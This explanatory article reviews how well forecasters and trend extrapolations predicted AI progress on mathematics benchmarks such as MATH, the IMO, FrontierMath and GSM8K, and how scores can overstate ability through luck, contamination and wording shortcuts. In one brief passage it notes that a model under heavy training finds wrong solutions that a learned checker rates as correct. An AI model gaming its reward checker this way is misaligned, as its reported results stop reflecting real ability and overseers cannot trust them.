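OpenAI announced a gold-medal score on 19 July 2025, and Google DeepMind also reached gold that month. Each company's system solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points, the minimum for gold that year. The table compares the main forecasts from 2022 by Brier score, where lower is better.

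| Forecaster | Chance of gold by 2025 | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | At least 16% | 0.71 or less |
| Tournament experts | 8.6% | 0.84 |
| Christiano | 8% | 0.85 |
| Tournament superforecasters | 2.3% | 0.95 |

All of these scores are bad. Yudkowsky's was the best, but he had not claimed that gold was more likely than not. Christiano had invited him to state a higher probability if he had one, so that Yudkowsky could claim more credit, and then treated his forecast as exactly 16%.

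Even then, the terms were open to dispute. *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, the market's page, quotes Yudkowsky's forecast as being about "the technical capability existing by end of 2025", which clearly happened. Christiano's version required an AI that was built before the contest and met the time limits and other conditions of the Grand Challenge. The Challenge also required the system to be open source, which Yudkowsky had dismissed as a foolish obstacle, and the winning systems did not meet that condition. Yudkowsky should get the point if the question is what AI could do.

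Christiano's forecast about the hardest problem did better. He had set a rule in advance for identifying that problem. It was normally problem 6, but it was problem 3 if problem 3 was combinatorics and problem 6 was algebra. That exception applied in 2024, when DeepMind's system solved problem 6, which only five human contestants managed, but did not solve problem 3. In 2025, the hardest problem by his rule was problem 6, which both winning systems missed.

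AFP reported in *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* (July 2026) that the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu had announced perfect scores for their AI systems at the 2026 IMO. Seven of the 666 human contestants also had perfect scores, according to NDTV's *AI Just Solved One Of World's Toughest School Math Test Perfectly* (July 2026).

#### Forecasts made closer to the date

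Crowds did better when the event was nearer. In early 2025, the median forecast from 21 people on Metaculus' *When will a publicly-available LLM achieve gold on the International Math Olympiad* (2024) was December 2025. They put a quarter of the probability before late June 2025 and a quarter after mid-September 2026. AI systems first achieved gold in July 2025, but the public could not yet use them. After those results, the median forecast for a publicly available model was July 2026, and the median on Metaculus' *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021) was August 2026.

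At that stage, Metaculus users' median date for a perfect AI score on the Putnam was January 2028. Axiom's system solved all 12 problems in December 2025, although it needed extra time for four of them.

### When forecasters were right or too optimistic

The clearest case of misplaced optimism is Metaculus' *By May 2020, will a single language model obtain an average score* (2019), which asked whether one model would average 90% on SuperGLUE, a set of language understanding tests. The crowd of 74 forecasters gave this an 85% chance. Their confidence is easy to understand, because Google's T5 model had scored 88.9% in October 2019, two months before forecasting closed. But no model reached 90% in time, and the forecast earned a Brier score of 0.72, slightly worse than Yudkowsky's on the IMO. Models passed 90% around the start of 2021, less than a year after the deadline.

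Adversarial CIFAR-10 measures whether a system can still recognise small pictures after an attacker has changed them slightly to cause mistakes. Progress on it was slower than the Hypermind crowd expected, in the same year that scores on MATH rose by more than 40 points. Resistance to such attacks seems to have improved separately from skill at mathematics, so a forecaster who expected all benchmarks to rise quickly would have done worse on this one.

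#### The 2025 AI Digest survey

The AI Digest, a website about AI progress, asked people to predict scores on five benchmarks for the end of 2025. Epoch AI, which analysed the results with the AI Digest and a forecasting group, counted 421 participants. They came mainly through the AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X, and they were not typical of AI researchers. Half of them expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people.

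The survey's median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. This is less impressive than it looks, because errors in opposite directions partly cancelled out. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25%, when the previous best was 2%. The median forecast was around 30% below the final result among people who answered before the announcement, and around 10% above it among those who answered afterwards. The 25% was OpenAI's own figure. In Epoch AI's tests, which were used to resolve the forecasting question, o3's highest score was closer to 18.7%.

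Other forecasters overreacted more. In May 2025, Epoch AI's analyst predicted that the score would clearly exceed 50% and thought 75% was a reasonable forecast. About three-quarters of the problems were at undergraduate or graduate level, and it seemed plausible that AI would soon solve most of those. But a problem's level turned out to be a poor guide to whether AI could solve it. A Metaculus forecast from early 2025 predicted that the best FrontierMath score at the end of the year would be 64.7%.

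The survey's participants were also too optimistic about SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems taken from real software projects. They predicted 88%, but the best score was 80.9%. Several argued that companies were working hard on this benchmark in particular and that scores usually climb quickly once they pass the middle of the range. Epoch AI found both arguments sensible and had no good explanation for the shortfall.

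On Cybench, a set of tasks from cybersecurity competitions, participants predicted that the highest published score would be 62%, and it was 82%. Some had not looked at the trend. Others thought companies would avoid publishing high scores for fear of drawing attention to what their models could do in a cyberattack.

Participants could also give an 80% range for each answer. If they were well calibrated, about 80% of the ranges should contain the result.

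| Question | Ranges that contained the result |
|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified | 87.0% |
| RE-Bench (open-ended machine-learning research problems) | 86.6% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath | 76.5% |
| Cybench | 70.0% |
| Combined revenue of three AI companies | 57.7% |

The average across the five benchmarks is 81%, which is very good. But only about 130 to 150 people gave a usable range for each benchmark, and they may have been the more careful ones. Five benchmarks in one year are also a small sample, however many people predict them. Participants did much worse on revenue, expecting $16 billion a year when the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

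Participants who expected machines to surpass people at every task by 2030 predicted higher benchmark scores than those who expected it later. Even though progress was rapid, their forecasts were slightly less accurate, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

The AI Digest has since opened a survey for 2026. In November 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute introduced LEAP, a panel of experts who make repeated predictions about AI. Asking the same people each time should make it easier to tell whether experts changed their minds or different experts answered, which was hard to tell in the AI Impacts surveys.

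### Do forecasters always underestimate progress?

The misses on MATH and the IMO have encouraged a belief that forecasts about AI are always too cautious. One way to test this is to compare the rise in the score that people expected with the rise that occurred. For the 2022 forecast on MATH, the ratio is

(50.3 − 6.9) / (12.7 − 6.9) = 7.5,

so the score rose 7.5 times as much as the crowd had expected. A ratio below 1 means that the forecast was too optimistic. The table uses the best score at the start of each forecast, before o3 in the case of the 2025 survey.

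| Forecast | Start | Forecast score | Result | Actual rise ÷ expected rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, Hypermind, for June 2022 | 6.9% | 12.7% | 50.3% | 7.5 |
| Cybench, AI Digest, for end of 2025 | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.7 |
| MATH, Hypermind in 2022, for June 2023 | 50.3% | 64.1% | 69.6% | 1.4 |
| OSWorld, AI Digest, for end of 2025 | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 1.4 |
| RE-Bench, AI Digest, for end of 2025 | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 1.1 |
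| FrontierMath, AI Digest, for end of 2025 | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 1.0 |
| MATH, Metaculus in 2022, for June 2023 | 50.3% | 74% | 69.6% | 0.8 |
| SWE-Bench Verified, AI Digest, for end of 2025 | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.8 |

Most errors in the table are underestimates, including by far the largest. But doubling every expected rise in response to the MATH result would have produced forecasts of 78% on FrontierMath and an impossible 121% on SWE-Bench Verified. It would have improved the Cybench forecast and made the OSWorld forecast worse.

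The list is also not a fair sample of forecasts, because people write about the ones that went badly wrong, and MATH became famous for that reason. Open Philanthropy's tournament is better evidence because its questions were chosen before anyone knew the answers. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, analysed the 69 questions that had resolved. If forecasts are unbiased, the results should fall evenly across the forecast distributions, with half below the median, a tenth above the 90th percentile and so on. Taken together, the 69 results were consistent with this.

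Benchmark scores tended to be higher than forecast, while computing power and the number of research papers tended to be lower, so the errors cancelled out in the total. Prieto suggests that AI may improve surprisingly fast on well-defined tests while its wider effects lag behind, but doubts whether all the non-benchmark questions were good measures of AI progress. Some were about the world's largest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations. Others were about the number of new papers over about six months, a period in which conference dates can affect the count more than the field's growth does.

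The main weakness of these forecasts was low accuracy rather than bias. Prieto measured accuracy with a score based on the logarithm of the probability that a forecast gave to the true value. Spreading probability evenly over the permitted range scores zero. The average was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for numerical questions on Metaculus as a whole, and about 30% of the forecasts did no better than an even spread. When the crowd was too optimistic, the result often fell below the 10th percentile of its forecast. Neither having more forecasters nor forecasting closer to the result made a clear difference.

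Forecasts on an earlier set of Metaculus questions scored better. In late 2019 and early 2020, a group of leading Metaculus forecasters and AI safety experts made predictions on a separate part of the site, probably the one Lagerros and Goldhaber worked with. They averaged 1.77 on the 11 numerical questions that had resolved and showed no bias in either direction. The sample is too small to show whether the better scores came from the experts, the questions or luck.

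The evidence suggests that crowds have usually underestimated progress on benchmarks, most of all when the best score was still low. Nobody had much experience with MATH when the record was 6.9%, and a single announcement, Minerva, then brought most of the progress that the crowd had expected to take four years. After a score had jumped, some forecasters expected the next jump too soon, as with FrontierMath after o3. Forecasters therefore have good reason to allow for a sudden large rise when a benchmark is new and its best score is low, but much less reason to raise a forecast that already allows for one.

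## Predicting scores from trends

Most of the forecasts in these surveys and contests came from human judgement, and few forecasters showed their working. A trend forecast makes each step explicit, so anyone with the same data can repeat it and find out where it went wrong. It has four steps:

1. Choose an input, usually the date, the number of parameters, or the training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model.
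2. Transform the scores so that they should lie roughly on a straight line.
3. Fit the line to past results.
4. Extend it to the score of interest, and read off the date or size.

A model's release date is always known and is a proxy for everything that improves over time. Parameter count and training compute are more closely tied to a laboratory's spending decisions, but companies no longer publish them for most leading models.

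The second step is necessary because a percentage can't keep growing in a straight line. A system that gains 20 points a year from 50% would reach 110% after three years. Scores tend to follow an S-shaped curve instead. They rise slowly while nearly all the questions are too hard, quickly in the middle, and slowly again when only the hardest questions are left. The logit straightens this curve:

logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

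Here p is the score as a fraction, and p / (1 − p) is the number of right answers for each wrong one. A score of 50% has a logit of 0, 90% has a logit of 2.2 and 99% has a logit of 4.6, so going from 90% to 99% is a slightly larger increase in the logit than going from 50% to 90%. To turn a point x on the line back into a score, the forecaster uses the sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), which always lies between 0 and 1.

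The logit is undefined for a score of zero. It also assumes that scores can range from 0% to 100%, but guessing earns about 25% on a multiple-choice test with four options per question, and mistakes in the answer key can keep a perfect system below 100%.

### The projection of 10³⁵ parameters

The best-known trend forecast for a mathematics benchmark used model size. Hendrycks and colleagues assumed that scores on MATH would rise in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of parameters, N:

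score = a + b × log₁₀(N)

"Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset" (2021) concluded that a model would need about 10³⁵ parameters to score 40%, the lowest score among the six students tested. The largest version of GPT-3, OpenAI's leading language model at the time, had 1.75 × 10¹¹ parameters.

The figure is easy to reproduce from their table of results. A version of GPT-2, an earlier OpenAI model, scored 5.4% with 0.1 billion parameters, and one with 1.5 billion scored 6.9%. That is a gain of about 1.3 points for each tenfold increase in size. At that rate, gaining the remaining 33.1 points to reach 40% would take 26 more tenfold increases, or about 10³⁵ parameters (1.5 × 10⁹ × 10²⁶).

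The estimate of about 10³⁵ parameters is unreliable. The tested models span barely more than one tenfold increase in size, and the trend line extends through another 26 tenfold increases. Sampling error alone makes the slope very uncertain: with 5,000 test problems, the 95% interval for the 1.5-point gain is about 0.6 to 2.4 points, which gives estimates from 10²⁵ to 10⁷⁹ parameters. The choice of transformation matters almost as much. A logit line through the same two scores reaches 40% at about 10¹⁹ parameters, which is lower by a factor of 10¹⁶.

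All of these sizes are impractical, so the conclusion was sounder than the specific number. Hendrycks and colleagues predicted that bigger models alone would not reach 40%, and that progress would need "conceptual and algorithmic breakthroughs". They did not predict that 40% was far away.

Hendrycks and colleagues had also built a training set of over 100,000 exercises from the teaching website Khan Academy and about 5 million computer-generated problems. A model with 0.1 billion parameters trained on this set did about as well as a model 130 times larger that had not been trained on it, which suggested that progress might come from the choice of training data. A forecaster who plotted scores only against model size would have missed this.

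### What raised the scores

#### Mathematical text and written steps

Fifteen months later, Minerva scored 50.3% on MATH with 5.4 × 10¹¹ parameters. Lewkowycz and colleagues made it by further training PaLM, a general language model from Google, on web pages and scientific papers with the formulas kept intact. Their results show the separate effects of size, training data and voting.

| Parameters | PaLM | Minerva, one answer | Minerva, most common answer |
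|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 1.5% | 14.1% | 25.4% |
| 62 billion | 4.4% | 27.6% | 43.4% |
| 540 billion | 8.8% | 33.6% | 50.3% |

The smallest Minerva model scored higher than the largest PaLM model, which was more than 60 times its size. For the largest model, training on mathematical text added about 25 points and voting added about 17 more. PaLM's scores rose faster with size than GPT-2's had, but a straight line through the scores of the two larger PaLM models doesn't reach 40% until a few times 10¹⁸ parameters.

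Minerva also wrote out its working before each answer. A language model does a fixed amount of calculation for each fragment of text it produces, so writing a longer solution lets it do more calculation. It can also reread its earlier steps, which helps with the intermediate values that were a major difficulty for DeepMind's 2019 network.

In 2021, Hendrycks and colleagues had their best model write out its steps before answering, and its score fell from 6.9% to 5.3%. They suspected that one wrong step led the model into others. A similar model, given a correct solution with only the final answer missing, supplied that answer only about 40% of the time. Writing out steps became useful once models made fewer mistakes in each step. Forecasters could not have predicted this from trends in the 2021 data, because the technique still lowered scores then.

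#### Checked steps

Voting fails when a model makes the same mistake repeatedly. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) trained a second model to choose among solutions. People labelled each step of 75,000 solutions written by a version of GPT-4 as correct, incorrect or neutral, producing 800,000 labels. The second model learned to estimate the probability that each step was correct, and it scored a solution by multiplying these probabilities. A ten-step solution with 99% for every step scores about 90%, but a single step at 20% reduces the score to 18%.

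The system generated many solutions to each problem and submitted the one with the highest score. It solved 78.2% of 500 MATH problems, compared with 69.6% for voting. A checker that had learned only from final answers did only slightly better than voting, partly because a wrong argument sometimes reaches the right answer, and training on final answers rewards it.

Some of the labelled solutions were for 4,500 problems from the MATH test set, so the forecasting contests excluded this score. But the method also worked on 234 questions from exams newer than the model's training data, where the step checker scored 72.9% and voting scored 61.3%.

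#### Reinforcement learning of long reasoning

The next jump came from training the model that writes the solutions. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) announced o1, which scored 94.8% on MATH with a single answer per problem, compared with 60.3% for the earlier GPT-4o. On the 2024 AIME, o1 averaged 74%, up from GPT-4o's 12%.

OpenAI disclosed little about the method, but the Chinese company DeepSeek described a similar one in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). For each question, the model writes 16 solutions. A program checks the final answers and gives each solution a reward r, which is higher for a correct answer. It then compares each solution with the rest of the group:

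advantage = (r − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes solutions with a positive advantage more likely and solutions with a negative one less likely. If a correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns 0, and 4 of the 16 solutions are correct, each correct solution has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. The method therefore works only if the model can already solve some of its training problems, which the models of 2021 rarely could.

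DeepSeek's model learned to reason at length without being shown how. During training, its solutions grew from hundreds of tokens (word fragments) to thousands as it began checking its work and trying other approaches, and its AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek chose not to use a learned checker like the one Lightman and colleagues used, because a model under heavy training tends to find wrong solutions that the checker rates as correct.

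OpenAI found that o1's accuracy rose smoothly with more reinforcement learning and with more time to think about each question. These new inputs matter for trend forecasts because a graph of scores against parameters or ordinary training compute shows neither.

### A worked example with MATH

The following forecast is an illustration, not one that anybody published. Suppose that in mid-2023 a forecaster wanted to predict the best MATH score at the end of 2024 from the last two June records, 50.3% in 2022 and 69.6% in 2023. Their logits are 0.012 and 0.828, so the line rises by 0.816 a year. Two and a half years after the first record, it reaches

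0.012 + 2.5 × 0.816 = 2.05,

which converts back to 89%. The actual score was 94.8%. The line doesn't reach that level until January 2026, 16 months after OpenAI announced o1.

An error of six points is respectable, but its size depends on which records the forecaster uses. The table shows the same method applied to other pairs of records. It dates the 6.9% score to March 2021, when Hendrycks and colleagues published it.

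| Records that define the line | Forecast for the end of 2024 |
|---|---|
| 6.9% in March 2021, and still 6.9% the day before Minerva | 6.9% |
| 6.9% in March 2021 and 50.3% in June 2022 | 99% |
| 50.3% in June 2022 and 69.6% in June 2023 | 89% |
| 6.9% in March 2021 and 69.6% in June 2023 | 95% |

The last line is almost exactly right, but nobody in 2023 had a good reason to prefer it. The second line looks good for 2024 only because scores near the top have little room to differ. For June 2023 it gives 88%, which is 18 points too high. The first line is useless because a trend in dates gives no information about how fast a record will improve until the record has improved at least once.

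A straight line through the raw percentages for 2022 and 2023 would have given 98.6%, closer to the actual score than the logit line's 89%. The straight line would have passed 100% before the end of January 2025.

### Measures that pool many benchmarks

By September 2024, OpenAI considered MATH too easy to distinguish the best models. Extending the trend requires connecting it to harder tests. Epoch AI did this for school competitions by rating their problems on a common difficulty scale. In its 2025 data, public models solved over 95% of problems rated 2 to 5, which covers most of the AIME. GPT-5 solved 69% of those rated 6, and solved each of them at least once in four attempts, so it mainly lacked reliability. No model solved a problem rated 9. Within about a year, two companies had announced perfect scores at the IMO, so a score of zero was a poor predictor of how long the hardest problems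 would remain unsolved.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, applied the idea to AI benchmarks in general. They gave each model m a capability C and each benchmark b a difficulty D and a slope α, and assumed that

score = sigmoid(α_b × (C_m − D_b)).

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. A benchmark's slope is high if its questions are about equally hard, because scores then go from near zero to near 100% within a small range of capability. A computer program found the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best matched 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models can be compared even if they were never tested on the same benchmark, as long as other models' scores connect their benchmarks.

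The scale needs a fixed point, so Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande, a test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, which implies a WinoGrande score of 83%, and GPT-5 has 2.65, which implies 93%. The same difference in capability produces a small gap in scores on an easy test and a very large one on a test with a difficulty of 2.

The formula contains no dates, but the capability of the best models rose in roughly a straight line over time, by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67). Extending the line gives a capability of about 4.4 by October 2028. Ho and colleagues also checked what someone would have predicted by extending the line in September 2024, just before o1 came out. That forecast would have been only slightly too low over the next year, even though every model that set a new record in that period was a reasoning model like o1.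 MATH scores jumped much more than overall capability did.

Capability growth may still have accelerated. In the best fit with one bend, capability grows by 0.35 units a year before April 2024 and 0.69 afterwards. But when Ho and colleagues tried their detection method on simulated data with steady growth, it detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average, so the bend is weak evidence by itself.

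#### One number for many abilities

A pooled index assumes that a single number can describe a model. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula accounts for about 81% of the variation in scores on average. Some of the remaining variation is systematic. Anthropic's Claude models did better than their capability implied on programming and worse on questions with images, and an earlier analysis of nearly the same data found that they were also weak at mathematics. A forecast from the index could therefore be accurate for a company's next model overall but not for its mathematics scores. Difficulty estimates for new benchmarks are also unreliable and probably too high, because almost every model so far has scored near zero on them.

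*The Price of Intelligence* (2026) presents another pooled measure, which has a correlation of 0.93 with Epoch AI's index across 504 models and 0.88 with release date across 757. These correlations are weak evidence for the measure because, as the paper points out, almost any competent measure would show similar ones, since nearly everything about AI models has improved together. The paper's data don't settle whether capability is one thing or several.

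### How large the errors are

One way to test a forecasting method is to hide the later results, fit the line to the earlier ones and measure how far its predictions are from the hidden scores. This is a better test than checking how closely the line fits past scores, because a close fit doesn't show that the method can predict new ones. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) tested six methods this way, using 38 models and six benchmarks, including the hardest problems in MATH.

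Two methods predicted the score directly from the release date or from training compute. The other four first predicted a general measure of ability and then converted it into a score. This measure was either a weighted combination of the model's other benchmark scores or its Elo rating, a chess-style rating based on which of two models' answers people preferred. The table gives the typical error (root mean square) for the best models, in percentage points.

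| Intermediate measure | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Combined benchmark scores | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Even the best method was typically off by eight points, about the difference between voting and step checking on MATH. When the methods used an intermediate measure, the date predicted scores better than compute did, probably because the date also reflects improvements in training methods. There were few record-setting models to test on, so small differences in the table mean little.

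Other studies report much smaller errors on easier prediction problems. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a neural network that predicts a model's later scores from the model's earlier scores and how well the model predicts text. The network's average error on 66 tasks was 2.0 points, compared with 3.6 for a standard S-shaped curve. This is useful to a laboratory deciding whether to continue a training run, but it's much easier than predicting what an unknown model will score in two years. *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models* (2025) addresses a harder problem, predicting scores from a written description of the test alone. Exact scores were hard to predict, though it was easier to predict which of two similar tests would have the higher score.

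The size of the errors also varies by subject, and mathematics seems to be one of the worst. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) estimated the score that only the top 2% of models exceed at each level of training compute, then checked whether about 2% of the next period's models exceeded it. On four of six benchmarks, the share was within two percentage points of the target. On the hardest MATH problems, too many new models exceeded the estimated score, and the top 2% score for the same amount of compute kept rising.

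A comparison with base models, which have only learned to predict text, helps to explain this. Base models were already close to the limit on a test that relies on knowledge, but far below it on mathematics. Much of the mathematics score therefore depended on later training, and the methods for that were improving quickly.

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) found that task scores closely followed a straight-line trend, after a suitable transformation, in only 39% of the cases examined. Apparently harmless changes to an experiment could change the trend completely. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a more encouraging result, that a model's skill at predicting text corresponds closely to its abilities as long as the training data stay the same. That condition did not hold for Minerva, because its developers changed the training data.

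### Trend lines against human judgement

Pimpale and colleagues also made forecasts for January 2026, which can be compared with the survey medians in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. Both groups made their forecasts around the start of 2025.

| Benchmark | Trend forecast | Survey median | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 66% | 62% | 82% |
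| RE-Bench | 0.73 | 1.1 | 1.13 |

The trend was slightly closer on the first two and much worse on the third. The trend's RE-Bench forecast was for models with a simple setup, because no public results existed for more elaborate ones, so the comparison is a little unfair. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecasts might be too low because they ignored the gains from longer reasoning, but their forecast for SWE-Bench Verified was too high.

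The strongest argument for extrapolating trends is that pooled measures have improved steadily. New methods repeatedly broke the trend on MATH, but across dozens of benchmarks they arrived often enough to become part of the trend, so a forecaster can extend it without knowing what the next method will be. People who reason about particular obstacles tend to forget that others may find a way around them. Some survey participants reasoned this way about Cybench, citing how hard the tasks seemed.

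The case against extrapolating trends is strongest for a single new test, the subject of most milestone forecasts. There may be only one or two past scores, and the forecaster's choice of input, transformation and starting date can decide the result. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) also objects that extrapolation assumes continuity and can't predict breakthroughs or plateaus.

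A better-fitting curve doesn't remove this problem. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) finds that an S-shaped curve fits the length of tasks AI can complete better than the usual exponential one, and predicts that progress will soon level off. But it measures fit on the same data used to fit the curve, and its forecast assumes there will be no further breakthrough as large as reasoning.

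People can also use information that isn't in the scores yet. When Steinhardt's group made its forecast for June 2023, the raw trend on MATH was 2.9 points a month, which would have led to 85%. The group looked at other benchmarks, saw that progress usually slowed after a first large jump, and guessed that MATH would improve at 60% of its earlier speed. That gave 71%, close to the result. The group chose the 60% by judgement, but it needed the trend to turn that figure into a forecast.

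## How a score can rise without the ability

A correct forecast of a score can still mislead if the score overstates what the system can do. Lagerros and Goldhaber admitted that their exam question had this weakness, despite its detailed rules. Milestones depend on the best score on a benchmark, which tends to come from a system that has overfitted, meaning that it does better on this test than on similar ones. Luck, earlier exposure to the questions, or shortcuts that depend on their wording can cause this. A system can also reach right answers through faulty reasoning, which a test that checks only final answers can't detect.

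### Luck

Suppose that ten systems sit a 40-question exam, the size of the one DeepMind's Transformer took in 2019, and that each would get 66% right in the long run. If their errors are independent, the standard error of each score is

√(0.66 × 0.34 / 40) ≈ 0.075,

or 7.5 percentage points. The best of ten such scores lies on average about 1.5 standard errors above the middle, so the winner should get about 77%. Each system has only a 36% chance of reaching 70%, but there is a 99% chance that at least one will. The milestone falls although none of the systems deserves it.

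On a test of 5,000 questions, such as the MATH test set, the standard error is only 0.67 points. Picking the best of ten adds about one point, and none of the ten has a realistic chance of reaching 70%.

Real systems tend to miss the same hard questions, so the effect is smaller than this. If any two systems' scores have correlation ρ, the winner's expected lead is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). With a correlation of 0.5, the winner of the 40-question exam should still get about 74%.

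A model's score on a short test can vary widely with the choice of questions. Meta's small model Llama 3 8B scored between about 69% and 81% on 50 sets of 100 grade-school problems that differed only in their names and numbers. *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, an ICLR blog post, calculates that chance alone would produce a spread at least that wide. A developer who reported only the best set would make the model look several points better than it is.

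Testing the winner again on new questions removes much of the problem, because luck on the first exam doesn't carry over to the second. In the example, requiring the winner to score at least 70% again lowers the chance of a false milestone from 99% to 36% if the second exam has 40 questions, and to about 5% if it has 400.

### Questions the model has seen before

Contamination occurs when a model's training data contains test questions or near copies of them. It is hard to avoid because companies collect training text from the web, where most benchmarks are available.

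In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) measured this effect by building GSM1k, a set of new problems in the style of GSM8K. People wrote the problems without help from any language model. Other people then solved each one without seeing the intended answer, and the researchers discarded any problem where the two answers differed. After further checks, and after matching the size of the answers to those in GSM8K, they kept 1,205 of the 2,108 problems.

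A lower score on GSM1k could also mean that the new problems were harder, so the researchers compared the difficulty of the two sets. People who saw four GSM8K problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing. Others had 15 minutes to solve as many problems as they could, and solved an average of 4.1 GSM8K problems and 4.4 new ones. Two models whose training data predated GSM8K did about equally well on both sets.

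Some newer models scored up to 8% lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K. The gap appeared in almost every version of the Phi and Mistral models, while the leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic showed little or none. Even the models with large gaps had learned skills that carried over to new problems. Phi-2 scored 6% lower on GSM1k but still solved over half of its problems.

Contamination seems to explain only part of the gap between GSM8K and GSM1k scores. Models usually give higher probabilities to text they saw in training, and those that gave GSM8K higher probabilities tended to have larger gaps, but the correlation was moderate. The Llemma models had almost no gap, although their public training data include a few GSM8K problems, while one of the models with the largest gaps gave GSM8K a fairly low probability. Zhang and colleagues suspect that some developers trained on material resembling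 the benchmark or kept the model version that scored highest on it, which would again be selection from noise. Several little-known models near the top of a public leaderboard also did much worse on GSM1k.

Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a gap. The company is unlikely to have cleaned the training data for that model alone, so Zhang and colleagues think a strong enough model learns the skill even if it has seen the test. If they are right, contamination distorts the scores of weak models more than those of the strongest models, which milestone forecasts are usually about.

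#### Old and new versions of the same exam

Stronger models can gain from contamination too, as AIME scores show. *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) compared models' scores on the 2024 and 2025 exams, using human results to adjust for the change in difficulty. A model that matches a given percentile of contestants in one year should match roughly the same percentile in the other. Many models scored 10 to 20 points higher on the 2024 exam than this method predicts, and one, QwQ-Preview-32B, scored about 40 points higher.

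Contamination explains the gap better than a change in difficulty that affects AI and people differently, although such a change could produce the same pattern. The gap was much smaller for the HMMT, a student-run contest that is less well known and so less likely to appear in training data.

A new exam can be contaminated if similar problems are already online. Balunovic and colleagues used an AI research tool to search for earlier versions of the 2025 problems, and found close matches for 8 of the 30 AIME problems and 1 of the 30 HMMT problems. Most of these were easy problems that good models would have solved anyway.

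GPT-5 later scored 95% on the 2025 AIME and 88% on the 2025 HMMT, compared with 84% and 67% for the top 1% of human contestants. But OpenAI released it six months after both contests, so it too may have trained on the problems. Models released before an exam give better evidence. On the February 2025 HMMT, models released before September 2024 scored under 10%. Reasoning models such as o1 did much better, and contamination can't explain the improvement because they also came out before the contest.

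Newer systems have also done well on new exams, including the 2025 Putnam and the 2026 IMO. Contamination probably helped AI reach some school-level milestones a little earlier, but it isn't the reason AI can reach them now.

### Shortcuts in the wording

A model that has never seen a question may still depend on it being written in a familiar form. For example, DeepMind's 2019 Transformer got a sum wrong because the question had no full stop. Researchers test for this by altering questions and checking whether scores fall.

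*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024), the best-known test of this kind, turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates with blanks for names and numbers, and filled in each template 50 ways. Of the 25 models tested, 21 scored higher on the original problems than on a typical set of variants. Changing the numbers affected scores more than changing the names, and adding conditions to a problem lowered them even more.

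Adding irrelevant facts lowered scores the most, by up to 65%. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, and five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. He has 190 kiwis, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that language models imitate the steps of solutions in their training data rather than reason logically.

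#### Objections to GSM-Symbolic

The variants were probably harder than the originals. In one template, about a child's toys, the original total was 62, but the variants used totals from 100 to 500. Models make more arithmetic mistakes with larger numbers, even when they understand the problem. ICLR Blogposts estimated that the small model Phi-3.5-mini would do all the arithmetic in this problem correctly 86.6% of the time with numbers near the originals, and 82.1% of the time with the larger ones. If other templates are similar, that would explain most of the model's 5.9-point drop. For Llama 3 8B, the difference was under one point.

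*The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) confirmed that the variants contain larger numbers overall. It also retested 20 of the models with a method that accounts for differences in difficulty between templates. Only eight showed a statistically significant change between originals and variants, and the larger numbers accounted for half of those cases. For five of the eight, the change was no longer significant under any of four other prompts, two of which had the model write a program to do the calculation.

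A drop that isn't significant may still be real, since a small effect is easy to miss with 100 original problems. But chance could also explain why 21 of 25 models did worse on the variants. All the models faced the same 100 originals, so if those happened to be slightly easier, nearly all the models would do worse on the variants.

The results for irrelevant facts have a different problem, which is that a reasonable reader might take some of those facts into account. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) describes a new version of that test, created because Apple, where most of the original team worked, had not released its questions. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote an irrelevant addition for each of 945 usable questions, and GPT-5.5 then judged whether a reasonable reader might take it into account. One rejected addition said that three of a basketball player's baskets were later confirmed as two-pointers,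 not three-pointers. An accepted one offered a discount on purchases of 50 or more items in a question about a smaller purchase.

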